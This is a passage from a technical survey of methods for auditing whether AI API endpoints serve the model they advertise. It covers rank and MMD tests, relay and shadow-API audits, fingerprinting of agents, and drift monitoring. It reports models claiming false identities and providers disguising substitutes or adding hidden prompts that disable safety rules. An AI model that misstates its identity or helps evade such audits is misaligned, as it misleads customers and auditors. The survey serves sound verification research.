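Zhu and colleagues designed their test for an auditor who has the declared weights and wants to send each prompt only once. She can then use ordinary user questions, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise. For each question, she gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from her local copy.

She gives every answer a score that depends on how surprising its words are to the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The auditor looks up the rank of the token that the answer actually contains, takes its logarithm and averages over the answer. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and unlikely words raise the score. She then works out where the endpoint's score $s_i$ on question $i$ falls among the $m$ local scores $s_{ij}$:

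$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\right)$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 90 of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's and none score the same, $r_i$ is 0.9.

If the endpoint really runs the declared model in the same way, its answer and the 100 local answers are 101 draws from one distribution. Nothing sets the endpoint's draw apart, so it's equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many questions, about a tenth of the values should therefore fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A substitute that chooses words the declared model finds unlikely will have too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic $W$ measures the departure from an even spread. If $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the $n$ values sorted from smallest to largest, it is:

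$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Evenly spread ranks don't prove that two systems are equal, although equal systems must produce them. Two quite different answers can have the same score. Deviations from an even spread can also cancel out across questions, for example if the endpoint's answers rank too high on half of the questions and too low on the rest.

To measure power against partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues let the share of answers from the substitute rise from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over all shares. A test that noticed nothing until the share reached 40% and always raised the alarm after that would score 0.60. A score near 0.05 means that the test did no better than its false alarm rate. They compared their test with the MMD test at 100 requests each:

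| What the endpoint ran instead | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that disables safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test also did better when Llama and Mistral were fine-tuned on 500 examples, either harmless instructions or answers to harmful questions, and it detected the change within the first pass through the data. It scored higher when one model completely replaced another. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. The hidden prompt was the easiest change in the table to detect, although it doesn't alter the weights.

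The tests mostly agreed on real services, but not on a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face. The MMD test rejected it in every trial, and the rank test rejected it in 19%. The endpoint was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and distorted the MMD test's Hamming comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test rejected the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

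### A harmless change of hardware

If a provider moves a model to a different type of graphics processor, the model's answers can change even when everything else stays the same. An exact test should reject the new endpoint, although no customer is worse off.

Zhu and colleagues compared the answers of three models when run on two Nvidia processors, the A6000 and the A100. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the rank test rejected equality in 9.4% of trials for Llama, 5.8% for Mistral and 6.0% for Gemma. The MMD test rejected it in 14.2%, 13.8% and 8.4%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues treat none of these differences as significant because they require a rejection rate above 50%.

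The objection matters little at 100 requests, because the new hardware usually passes an exact test. But some of these rejection rates are higher than chance would easily explain over 500 trials. Either the processors differ slightly or the tests raise somewhat more false alarms than they should, and the experiment doesn't show which. If the difference is real, the rejection rate will climb as the auditor collects more answers, and she would then be rejecting the endpoint for a hardware difference she never meant to prohibit. She can avoid this by running her reference on several processors before the audit and accepting whatever variation she finds.

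Ordinary differences in configuration cause much more trouble than differences in hardware. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Model Equality Testing on honest endpoints under six configurations with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. The test rejected 29 of the 30 cases. *KBF* promotes a competing method, and the MMD test was never meant to ignore such changes, but commercial services make them all the time.

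### Allowing for legitimate settings

One remedy is the composite null hypothesis introduced earlier, which accepts any configuration on a list of legitimate ones. Gao and colleagues listed two numerical precisions. *API-TAIL* uses lists of 16 to 19 configurations, with various temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words. A long list can reduce a test's power. When *API-TAIL*'s developers, at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated their own adaptations of the rank test and the MMD test to the same list, both tests had zero power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

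*API-TAIL* recovers some of that power by using the difference between shifting all the answers a little and replacing a few. It scores each answer by how much more surprising it is to the declared model than a typical answer would be:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t-H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature $T$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance $s_t$ would have if the declared model had generated the token.

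The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This corrects for most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. Then she counts the answers that still score above 3. This count includes many of a substitute's answers because they tend to stay surprising at any temperature. To set the threshold, she simulates honest audits under every configuration on the list, finds the count that each exceeds only 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these counts. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

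The result depends on what the list includes. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B appears to apply a repetition penalty on its own endpoint. When the list contained no penalties, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers, and adding penalties to the list lowered the rate to 3.5%. An auditor with an incomplete list could therefore accuse a developer of not serving its own model. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the provider declared.

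The test also missed some substitutes. When the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The test detected the same release from another provider 93% of the time with 400 requests and only a tenth of the answers substituted. Detection can therefore depend as much on how a provider serves the substitute as on which model it is.

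### A cheap test for relays

Many customers buy access through a *relay*, a service that passes requests for many models on to other companies. The models are often closed, so an auditor can't run a trusted copy, but she can usually buy answers from the official endpoint. In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues proposed a test that needs only short text answers from the relay and the official endpoint (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*).

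The auditor uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask for a choice from a small set, such as a number, letter or colour. She collects 1,000 answers to each from the official endpoint once and stores the counts. Each audit then takes 50 answers per prompt from the relay, or 250 requests. For every prompt she calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed count $O$ of each answer with the count $E$ expected if both endpoints had the same distribution:

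$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose the official endpoint picked "7" 600 times out of 1,000, and the relay picked it 25 times out of 50. The statistic is about 2.0 and the p-value about 0.16. One prompt and 50 answers aren't enough to establish a gap of ten percentage points.

Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

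The tangent becomes very large when a p-value is close to zero, so one informative prompt can decide the result. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. This helps when models differ sharply on one question and hardly at all on the others. The test is weaker when every prompt gives a little evidence. Five p-values of 0.16 combine to 0.16, whereas adding the five chi-squared statistics in this example would give about 0.08.

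The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models, with one as the declared model and another as its substitute. The hardest case was a relay that claimed to serve GLM-5.3 but served Tencent's Hy3, and even there the average p-value was about 0.005. For four declared models studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. That figure averages over 15 dishonest cases and one honest one, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. An audit of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the reference answers.

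The auditor can also estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute, if she assumes that this share is constant. In simulations with half of the requests diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000.

The test is also sensitive to configuration. Miao and colleagues kept the declared model in place and changed its settings in 26 ways. Under small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the test often rejected the other three models under some of these changes. When the researchers restricted the style or format of the answers, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. A relay that adds its own instruction may therefore fail as often as one that swaps the model. The researchers tested only endpoints whose models they knew and didn't audit a commercial relay.

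### What audits of resellers have found

Two other groups did test commercial services in 2026. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to closed models, often in countries where the official service isn't available, and don't document where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They audited the same eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

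Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed an identity check with LLMmap, a tool that predicts which model wrote a set of answers, and three more gave answers unusually far from those of the official model. The tool correctly identified all eight models when Zhang and colleagues queried them officially. Two of the services sold "GPT-5" endpoints whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two of the other failures are weaker evidence of cheating because the supposed substitute was the more expensive model (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), and a reseller would gain nothing from that swap.

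Zhang and colleagues also applied Model Equality Testing, using up to four sets of questions per model. The test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. If every endpoint had served its declared model, chance would produce about three rejections at the 5% level. The three services had 19, 7 and 14 rejections out of 22 comparisons each. In a separate trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the test flagged 4.7% of the cases where the declared model was served and missed 18.7% of the substitutions, so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an endpoint serves its declared model.

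The choice of questions can change the result, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three services. The equality test found no difference on competition mathematics problems, so an audit using only those problems would have passed every service. But the same test rejected all three on two sets of harmful requests. On a medical exam, the official model scored 84% and the resold versions about 37%. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, but the services may have been running the right model with the wrong settings.

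Fang and colleagues ask the relays questions about obscure numerical facts. They keep only the questions to which the official model gives the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong, and count how often the relay disagrees. The test allows for the official model sometimes disagreeing with its own earlier answers, which Claude Opus 4.6 did on 4.3% of 681 questions. With a margin added for sampling error, a relay fails at a disagreement rate of about 8%.

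They report detailed results for 28 endpoints on six anonymous relay platforms. Seven endpoints failed, six of them advertised as Claude models. None of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints failed. On one platform, the endpoint advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official model on 48% of the questions, far more than the tolerance was meant to cover. Two of the seven failures were close to the threshold, however, with disagreement of 8.2% and 9.0%. The 25% failure rate isn't evidence of an improvement over the 46% in the shadow API study, because the services, models and tests were all different.

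Seven platforms sold the Claude models at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version of Opus 4.6 failed on five of the seven platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. For Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper version failed on two platforms and the more expensive version on one. Average disagreement was around 16% in the cheaper tiers and 5% to 8% in the others. One would expect this pattern if some platforms were substituting cheaper models to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take independent evidence.

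## Identifying the model from its answers and its actions

The tests described so far are for *verification*, in which an auditor checks whether an endpoint runs the declared model, using one reference and a threshold. If the endpoint fails, she may want to find out which model it runs instead. This is called *identification*, and it requires a reference for every candidate model.

An endpoint can be closer to the declared model than to any other reference model and still fail the check. Suppose the auditor measures distance in behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepts anything below 0.2. The endpoint is 0.35 from the declared model A, 0.50 from B and 0.60 from C. Model A is the closest match, but the endpoint is too far from it to pass. This would happen if the endpoint ran a model D for which the auditor has no reference.

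*Closed-set identification* assumes that the right model is on the auditor's list, so it always picks one. Here it would pick A and wrongly clear the provider. *Open-set identification* can also return "none of the known models", so the auditor must also decide how close a match has to be. High accuracy is easier to achieve in the closed-set case, but it doesn't measure how well a method detects a substitute that the auditor hasn't listed.

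### Asking the model for its name

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that few models correctly named themselves, and that those usually gave only a family name such as Llama or Phi. Only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Others named a competitor's product. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and SOLAR-10.7B as GPT-3. The usual cause is that developers train models on text that other models wrote. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists naming a competitor's product as one of several kinds of identity confusion, along with sending users to another company's documentation.

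Some later models identify themselves more accurately. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials but never their actual model name, so their answers wouldn't reveal a swap for a cheaper model of the same family. Other models still get even the developer wrong, as 11 of 41 did in *Just Ask* (2026).

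*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) put more pressure on 16 recent models by hiding the question of identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and following up as many as three times if the model evaded it. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6. The prompts were designed to elicit false claims, so a plain question would probably produce fewer. Krishna and Jain also assumed that each endpoint served the model it advertised, so if another model had been swapped in, its truthful answer would have been counted as false.

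A correct answer is weak evidence too, because a provider can write the declared name into the system prompt of a substitute. The question is still useful if the auditor compares the answer with what the declared model usually says, true or not. For example, Phi-3-mini's false claim to be GPT-4 helps tell it apart from Phi-3-medium, which correctly calls itself Phi. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" the most reliable question of this kind, because system prompts affected the answer less.

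### Eight questions and a learned classifier

LLMmap, the tool used in the shadow API audit described above, identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. Pasquini and colleagues built it for security testers who face an application with an unknown system prompt, temperature and set of retrieved documents. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different settings. The researchers started with about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's training, harmful requests, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?" and sentences that mix languages. Harmful requests work well because models word their refusals differently and the system prompt rarely changes the wording. An automatic search then picked eight candidates that work well together.

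An existing text-embedding model converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content. A small neural network takes the eight pairs and picks one of 42 known models. To train the network, the researchers ran every model under 75 configurations. They tested it under system prompts and other settings that weren't used in training. It picked the correct model 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only the first three questions.

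Adding a 43rd model to this classifier would require retraining it. A second version therefore produces a *signature*, a list of 384 numbers, and finds the closest match in a database. During training, the network learns to give similar signatures to answers from the same model and different signatures to answers from different models. This version was right 91% of the time, and 81% of the time for models that were in the database but were not used in training.

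Pasquini and colleagues call the second version open-set because the database can grow. But in both tests, the right model was in the database, and the tool always named a known model. They tested models missing from the database separately, with an extra classifier that checks whether the answers are close enough to any stored signature. This classifier was right a little over 82% of the time.

The closed-set version of LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. It mostly confused that model with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, another company's fine-tuned version of it. Although LLMmap confused these two related models, it usually failed to trace derived models to their parents in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), where it ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22.

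### Fingerprints from one-word answers

In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner replaces the eight unusual questions with ordinary ones that the auditor asks many times. The ten tasks, each in four languages, include naming a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Bruckner sent these 40 prompts to 165 models through the reseller OpenRouter, normally repeating each prompt 30 times per model, for about $34 in total. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while the number given most often was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3.

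He measures the distance between two models with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2},\qquad H(P)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if two models have the same distribution and 1 if they never give the same answer. If one model always answers "heads" and another does so half the time, the divergence is about 0.31. The fingerprint distance is the average divergence over all the prompts.

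Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from two different models were typically 0.46 apart. To turn these distances into a verdict, Bruckner uses the threshold at which the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts substitutes. Both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. He counted every pair of different models, and most pairs were unrelated, so the test probably makes more errors than this when the substitute is closely related to the declared model.

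Bruckner tested how the method handles a model with no reference of its own by removing each model in turn and finding its nearest neighbour. The neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Heavy further training can hide a model's origin. For example, a model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. By contrast, Palmyra X5, an endpoint that the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about as close as two halves of the same model's answers are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

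The fingerprint also depends on who serves the model. The same model at two providers was typically 0.227 apart, and 10 of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have served something other than the declared model or used different serving software, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The test also excludes models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o-series, because the visible word then depends on hidden text.

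### What actions add, and how much the harness matters

A coding agent's actions can help identify its model even when its final answer doesn't. Two models may write the same correct patch, but one may read five files and run the tests while the other edits the first file it opens. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) looked for such habits in public records of agents fixing bugs in real software. Her library, ProcGrep, reduces each record to a sequence of standard actions, such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and merges frequent sequences into larger units. A classifier using these units identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy barely changed when the test tasks were absent from the training data, so the classifier wasn't just recognising the tasks.

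An agent in this study is a model together with its harness, and the harness may explain part of that accuracy. Agents built on rigid harnesses were almost perfectly identifiable, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were the easiest to confuse. Oderinwale also compared agents with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here applied to their actions:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
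| A model and a smaller one trained on its trajectories, same harness | 0.250 |
| Models of one family from different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

Moving a model to another harness changed its actions about as much as replacing it with a model from another generation. The harness comparison seems to rest on one model, Claude 3.5, run in SWE-agent and Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed 13-step procedure for every task, which leaves the model few choices, so its actions might differ less between two more flexible harnesses.

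### LIDAR: three pairs of coding tasks

Wang and colleagues, who collect separate references for each harness, call their method for coding agents LIDAR. It doesn't wait for revealing behaviour to occur in ordinary work. The auditor gives the agent three small repair tasks, each in two versions:

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | No instruction to test | The prompt also asks the agent to run the tests and report the result |
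| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry |
| Resolve | Make a function trim user names and convert them to lower case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the function to keep capital letters |

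The first pair shows whether the agent checks its work without being asked. The second shows whether it retries after a failure, investigates the cause or starts to change the code. The third shows whether it obeys a prompt that tells it to follow the specification and explain any conflict.

Each version runs in a new session with a fresh copy of the files, and the six trajectories together form one *fingerprint sample*. LIDAR keeps the results of both versions instead of only the difference between them, because the difference would be zero both for an agent that tests its work in both versions and for one that tests in neither.

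LIDAR converts each sample into 272 numbers. 144 of them describe behaviour in particular versions, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit or claimed success without one. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six trajectories of measures such as how often the agent read a file. Model names, response times and file paths are not included. In one illustration, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected and edited the file and then replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file first, and MiniMax M3 also looked at related code and ran the tests.

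### From 272 numbers to a verdict

Before any audit, the auditor collects 15 samples from each known model in the same harness. One model can behave differently from one sample to the next, so LIDAR represents it by a cluster of points instead of a single average. If $x_{ci}$ is reference sample $i$ of model $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the model's average, the corresponding point is

$$m_{ci}=\mu_c+\lambda\,(x_{ci}-\mu_c)$$

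In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.25, which moves each sample three quarters of the way towards the average and so reduces the influence of unusual runs. LIDAR places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around every point and scores a new sample $x$ by how well it fits the whole mixture:

$$s_c(x)=\log\frac{e^{-d_{c1}^2/2t}+e^{-d_{c2}^2/2t}+\dots+e^{-d_{cn}^2/2t}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference samples of model $c$, $t$ (4 in the experiments) sets the width of the bells, and $d_{ci}$ is the distance from $x$ to point $m_{ci}$. The distance gives less weight to deviations that are common between runs of the same model, and it accounts for correlations between features. Fifteen samples are far too few to estimate how 272 features vary together, so LIDAR pools the samples of all the models to do this.

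Suppose there is only one feature, with a typical variation of 1. Model A's two reference samples have the values 0 and 4, and model B's have 4 and 8. The points for A are then 1.5 and 2.5, and those for B are 5.5 and 6.5. A new sample with the value 2 scores −0.03 for A and −1.91 for B, so A is the better match.

The highest score identifies the closest known model, but a sample from an unknown model also has a highest score. A second classifier therefore considers how good the best match is and how far ahead of the others it lies, and accepts or rejects it. The verdict then depends on the set of models that the declared identity allows:

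- *Supports the claim*: LIDAR accepts the match, and the matched model is in the allowed set.
- *Contradicts the claim*: LIDAR accepts the match, but the matched model isn't in the set.
- *Unknown*: LIDAR rejects the match.

### How well LIDAR performed

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses, with three other methods for comparison. They adapted Model Equality Testing to pick the reference with the closest distribution of answers. ZeroPrint, the other new name here, compares how a model's answers change when the auditor alters the question. With every model on the list, the methods picked the right one this often:

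| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 44.58% | 56.67% | 56.11% |
| ZeroPrint | 62.50% | 66.67% | 41.67% |
| Model Equality Testing | 77.08% | 81.25% | 66.67% |
| LIDAR | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |

The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing, because the researchers chose LIDAR's features and settings on the other two harnesses and didn't adjust them for it. The comparison slightly disadvantages the other methods, which were designed for direct questions, but it shows that LLMmap's 95% on chat applications doesn't carry over to a coding agent with newer models.

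No single habit was decisive, and even the most informative group of features typically supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence. Of the three pairs, removing the conflict between test and specification lowered accuracy the most, by about seven percentage points. Using only the A versions lowered it by about the same amount. Nine reference samples per model were nearly as good as 15, with average accuracies of 94.0% and 95.1% on OpenCode and OpenHands.

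For the open-set test, the researchers put 16 models on the list, two from each family. They used four more to train the second classifier and kept another four for the final test. Those last four came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, so the list included other models from the same families.

| Harness | Listed models correctly identified and accepted | Unlisted models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
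|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
| OpenHands | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of listed samples that LIDAR identifies correctly and the share of unlisted samples that it rejects. A method that rejected every sample would score 50%, so 80% is more modest than it sounds. LLMmap scored between 26% and 30% because it accepted at least 90% of the unlisted samples.

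The first column shows that LIDAR failed to identify between 24% and 29% of samples from listed models, either because it rejected them or because it chose another model. An honest provider could therefore receive a verdict of "unknown", so a single such verdict is weak grounds for an accusation.

### Disguised identity

A provider can try to hide a model by telling it not to reveal its name. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving six GLM and Qwen models a system instruction that suppressed or changed what they said about their identity. LIDAR still identified every sample correctly in OpenCode, but its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell from 97.2% to 91.7%. Also in mini-swe-agent, the accuracy of Model Equality Testing fell from 50.0% to 16.7%, and that of ZeroPrint fell from 33.3% to zero.

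In a second test, the researchers changed only the agent's final message by removing model names, adding a notice that the identity was withheld and tidying the spacing. LIDAR's accuracy didn't change in either harness. The accuracy of Model Equality Testing, which compares text character by character, fell from 83.3% to 16.7% in OpenCode. But LIDAR relies mostly on the agent's actions, which these changes didn't affect. The tests therefore don't show how LIDAR would perform if a provider trained a substitute to imitate the declared model's behavior, which a later section discusses.

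### AgentTrace: how an agent repairs its mistakes

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a narrower behaviour, asking an agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool call. Tools often accept only strictly formatted input, so a stray line break produces an error. The harness returns the error to the model, which tries again.

One of the test strings is "ID-892" with an invisible character after the hyphen. GPT-4o usually copies it correctly. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B split the string into unusual tokens and often insert a line break, which causes an error. Llama-3-8B then tends to cut the string short, which causes another error, while Llama-3-70B more often writes the line break in a form that the tool accepts. The first error suggests that the model isn't GPT-4o, and the next attempt helps to show which Llama model it is.

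To find good strings, AgentTrace changes candidates at random, keeps the best and repeats. It scores each string $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s)=G(s)+a\,V(s)+b\,D(s)$$

$G$ is how much more often the possible substitutes fail on the string than the declared model does. $V$ is the variance of the failure rates across all the models, and $D$ is how differently the models divide the string into tokens. If one model places its token boundaries at positions 2, 5 and 8 and another at 2, 6 and 8, they share two of the four distinct positions, so the distance between them is 0.5. The weights $a$ and $b$ set the importance of $V$ and $D$. The search also requires that the declared model rarely fails, so the strings are specific to one declared model.

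The auditor first learns how often each model produces each kind of error, and which repair it tends to try after which. This is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each step depends only on the one before (and here also on the initial error). The probability of a whole trace is the product of its steps:

$$P(\text{trace}\mid M)=P(E\mid M)\;P(r_1\mid E,M)\prod_{t\ge 2}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1},E,M)$$

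$E$ is the result of the first call and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the repairs. Suppose both Llama models make a certain error half the time, and the larger one then corrects the format 60% of the time and the smaller one 10% of the time. A trace with that error and that repair has probability 0.30 under the larger model and 0.05 under the smaller, a ratio of six to one. A second trace of the same kind raises the ratio to 36 to one. AgentTrace adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the traces and picks the model with the highest total. It divides the contribution of a long trace by the number of repairs, so that one agent stuck in a loop doesn't determine the result.

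Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five open-weight models, all instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. They identified the right model 65.2% of the time with one string, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with 50. With only the first result of each call, accuracy was 66.8%, and they could not distinguish the two Llama models from each other, or two Qwen models that also shared a tokenizer. Adding the order of the repairs raised accuracy to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order gave only 77.0% overall.

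These results aren't directly comparable with LIDAR's. The researchers used only six candidate models, all old by the standards of 2026, and tested no model outside that list. They also chose the strings based on how these six models handled them, so the strings may work less well on other models. The method needs a harness that reports errors and lets the model retry. Software that corrects the format or strips invisible characters before the input reaches the tool would remove much of the signal.

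### A sibling that isn't on the list

Suppose a provider advertises GLM-5.3 but serves GLM-5.3-Flash, and the auditor has a reference for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.3-Flash. A closed-set method has to choose one of the models it has references for, so if the two models behave similarly, it will probably choose GLM-5.3 and confirm the false claim. AgentTrace would have the same problem, although it distinguishes models from the same family well when it has references for both.

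LIDAR can reject the match. At its average rates in OpenCode, an endpoint running the declared model gets "supports the claim" about 76% of the time and an unlisted relative at most 15% of the time, so that verdict is at least five times as likely for the declared model. "Unknown" is at least 3.5 times as likely for the relative (85% against at most 24%). Both verdicts are useful evidence, but neither is conclusive alone.

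These averages rest on only four unlisted models, and a particular related model could be much harder to detect. The most similar pair Oderinwale found was a model and a smaller one trained on its trajectories. A provider that trained a cheap model this way would have a substitute that behaves much like the original. The auditor can make LIDAR stricter by splitting the calibration data differently. With one such split, it accepted only 2.5% of unlisted samples, but it correctly accepted only 59% of listed ones. A better precaution is to collect references for the declared model's cheaper relatives before the audit, since those are plausible substitutes.

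### An agent that uses several models

All these methods also assume that one model produces the whole sample. Suppose a provider declares model A but sends every request that follows a file read to a cheaper model B. Each of those calls is a substitution by Wang and colleagues' definition. But LIDAR combines six trajectories into one set of numbers. Those numbers might resemble neither model, which would give a verdict of "unknown", or they might resemble A closely enough to support the provider's claim. LIDAR has no verdict for "partly A", and the researchers leave agents that use several models to future work.

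The mixture could also be legitimate, for example if the provider declares that it uses both A and B. LIDAR might still return "unknown", because the auditor's references come from each model alone. She would need to collect references from the declared combination, and collect them again whenever the provider changed how it chooses between the models.

AgentTrace uses smaller units of evidence but adds them together. If six of ten strings reach model A and four reach B, the total will probably favour A, and the auditor will see no sign of B. She could examine each string separately, but one string identifies the model only about 65% of the time. If the provider switches models between an error and its repair, even a single trace comes from both models.

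One-word fingerprints are no better at detecting a small share of diverted requests. If a tenth of the answers come from another model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the declared model can be at most about 0.05, even if the two models never give the same answer. In Bruckner's data, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14 by chance. An auditor who suspects that a provider diverts only some requests would do better with a test designed to detect this, such as *API-TAIL*.

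## Detecting change over time, including fine-tuning

An auditor who has accepted an endpoint still needs to notice if it changes later. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour relative to its own baseline, and fine-tuning drift is drift caused by further training. Drift can be sudden, as when a provider loads new weights between one request and the next. It can also build up over days or weeks, as when a provider trains a model a little every night or sends a growing share of requests to a new version.

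Ordinary use doesn't reliably reveal either kind. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to see than a swap

In the earlier example, a provider fine-tunes model A on the shop's chats. If late refund claims make up 5% of requests, and the agent's rejection rate on them rises from 10% to 40%, only about 1.5 in every 100 answers turn out differently. The rest keep model A's vocabulary, habits and mistakes, whereas a swap to model B would change the wording of almost every answer. An auditor could test refunds directly if she knew that the training concerned them, but she usually doesn't know this.

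Training typically changes all of a model's weights, so it slightly shifts the scores of possible answers even on prompts that have nothing to do with refunds. Suppose "heads" and "tails" had equal scores, and training raises the score of "heads" by 0.1. At temperature 1, its probability goes from 50% to 52.5%. To detect this from text with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor would need about 6,300 answers each from before and after the change. The rank-based test described earlier detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, but it needs a local copy of the declared weights. Researchers have since built monitors that work without one.

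### Log probability tracking

Running a benchmark repeatedly is the obvious way to monitor an endpoint, but it's expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much cheaper check. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 log probabilities.

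In the example above, the log probability of "heads" rises from −0.693 to −0.644. One request would be enough to see this if the numbers were exact, but they fluctuate with server load and hardware. The auditor therefore repeats the request and averages the values for each token. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ are the averages for token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

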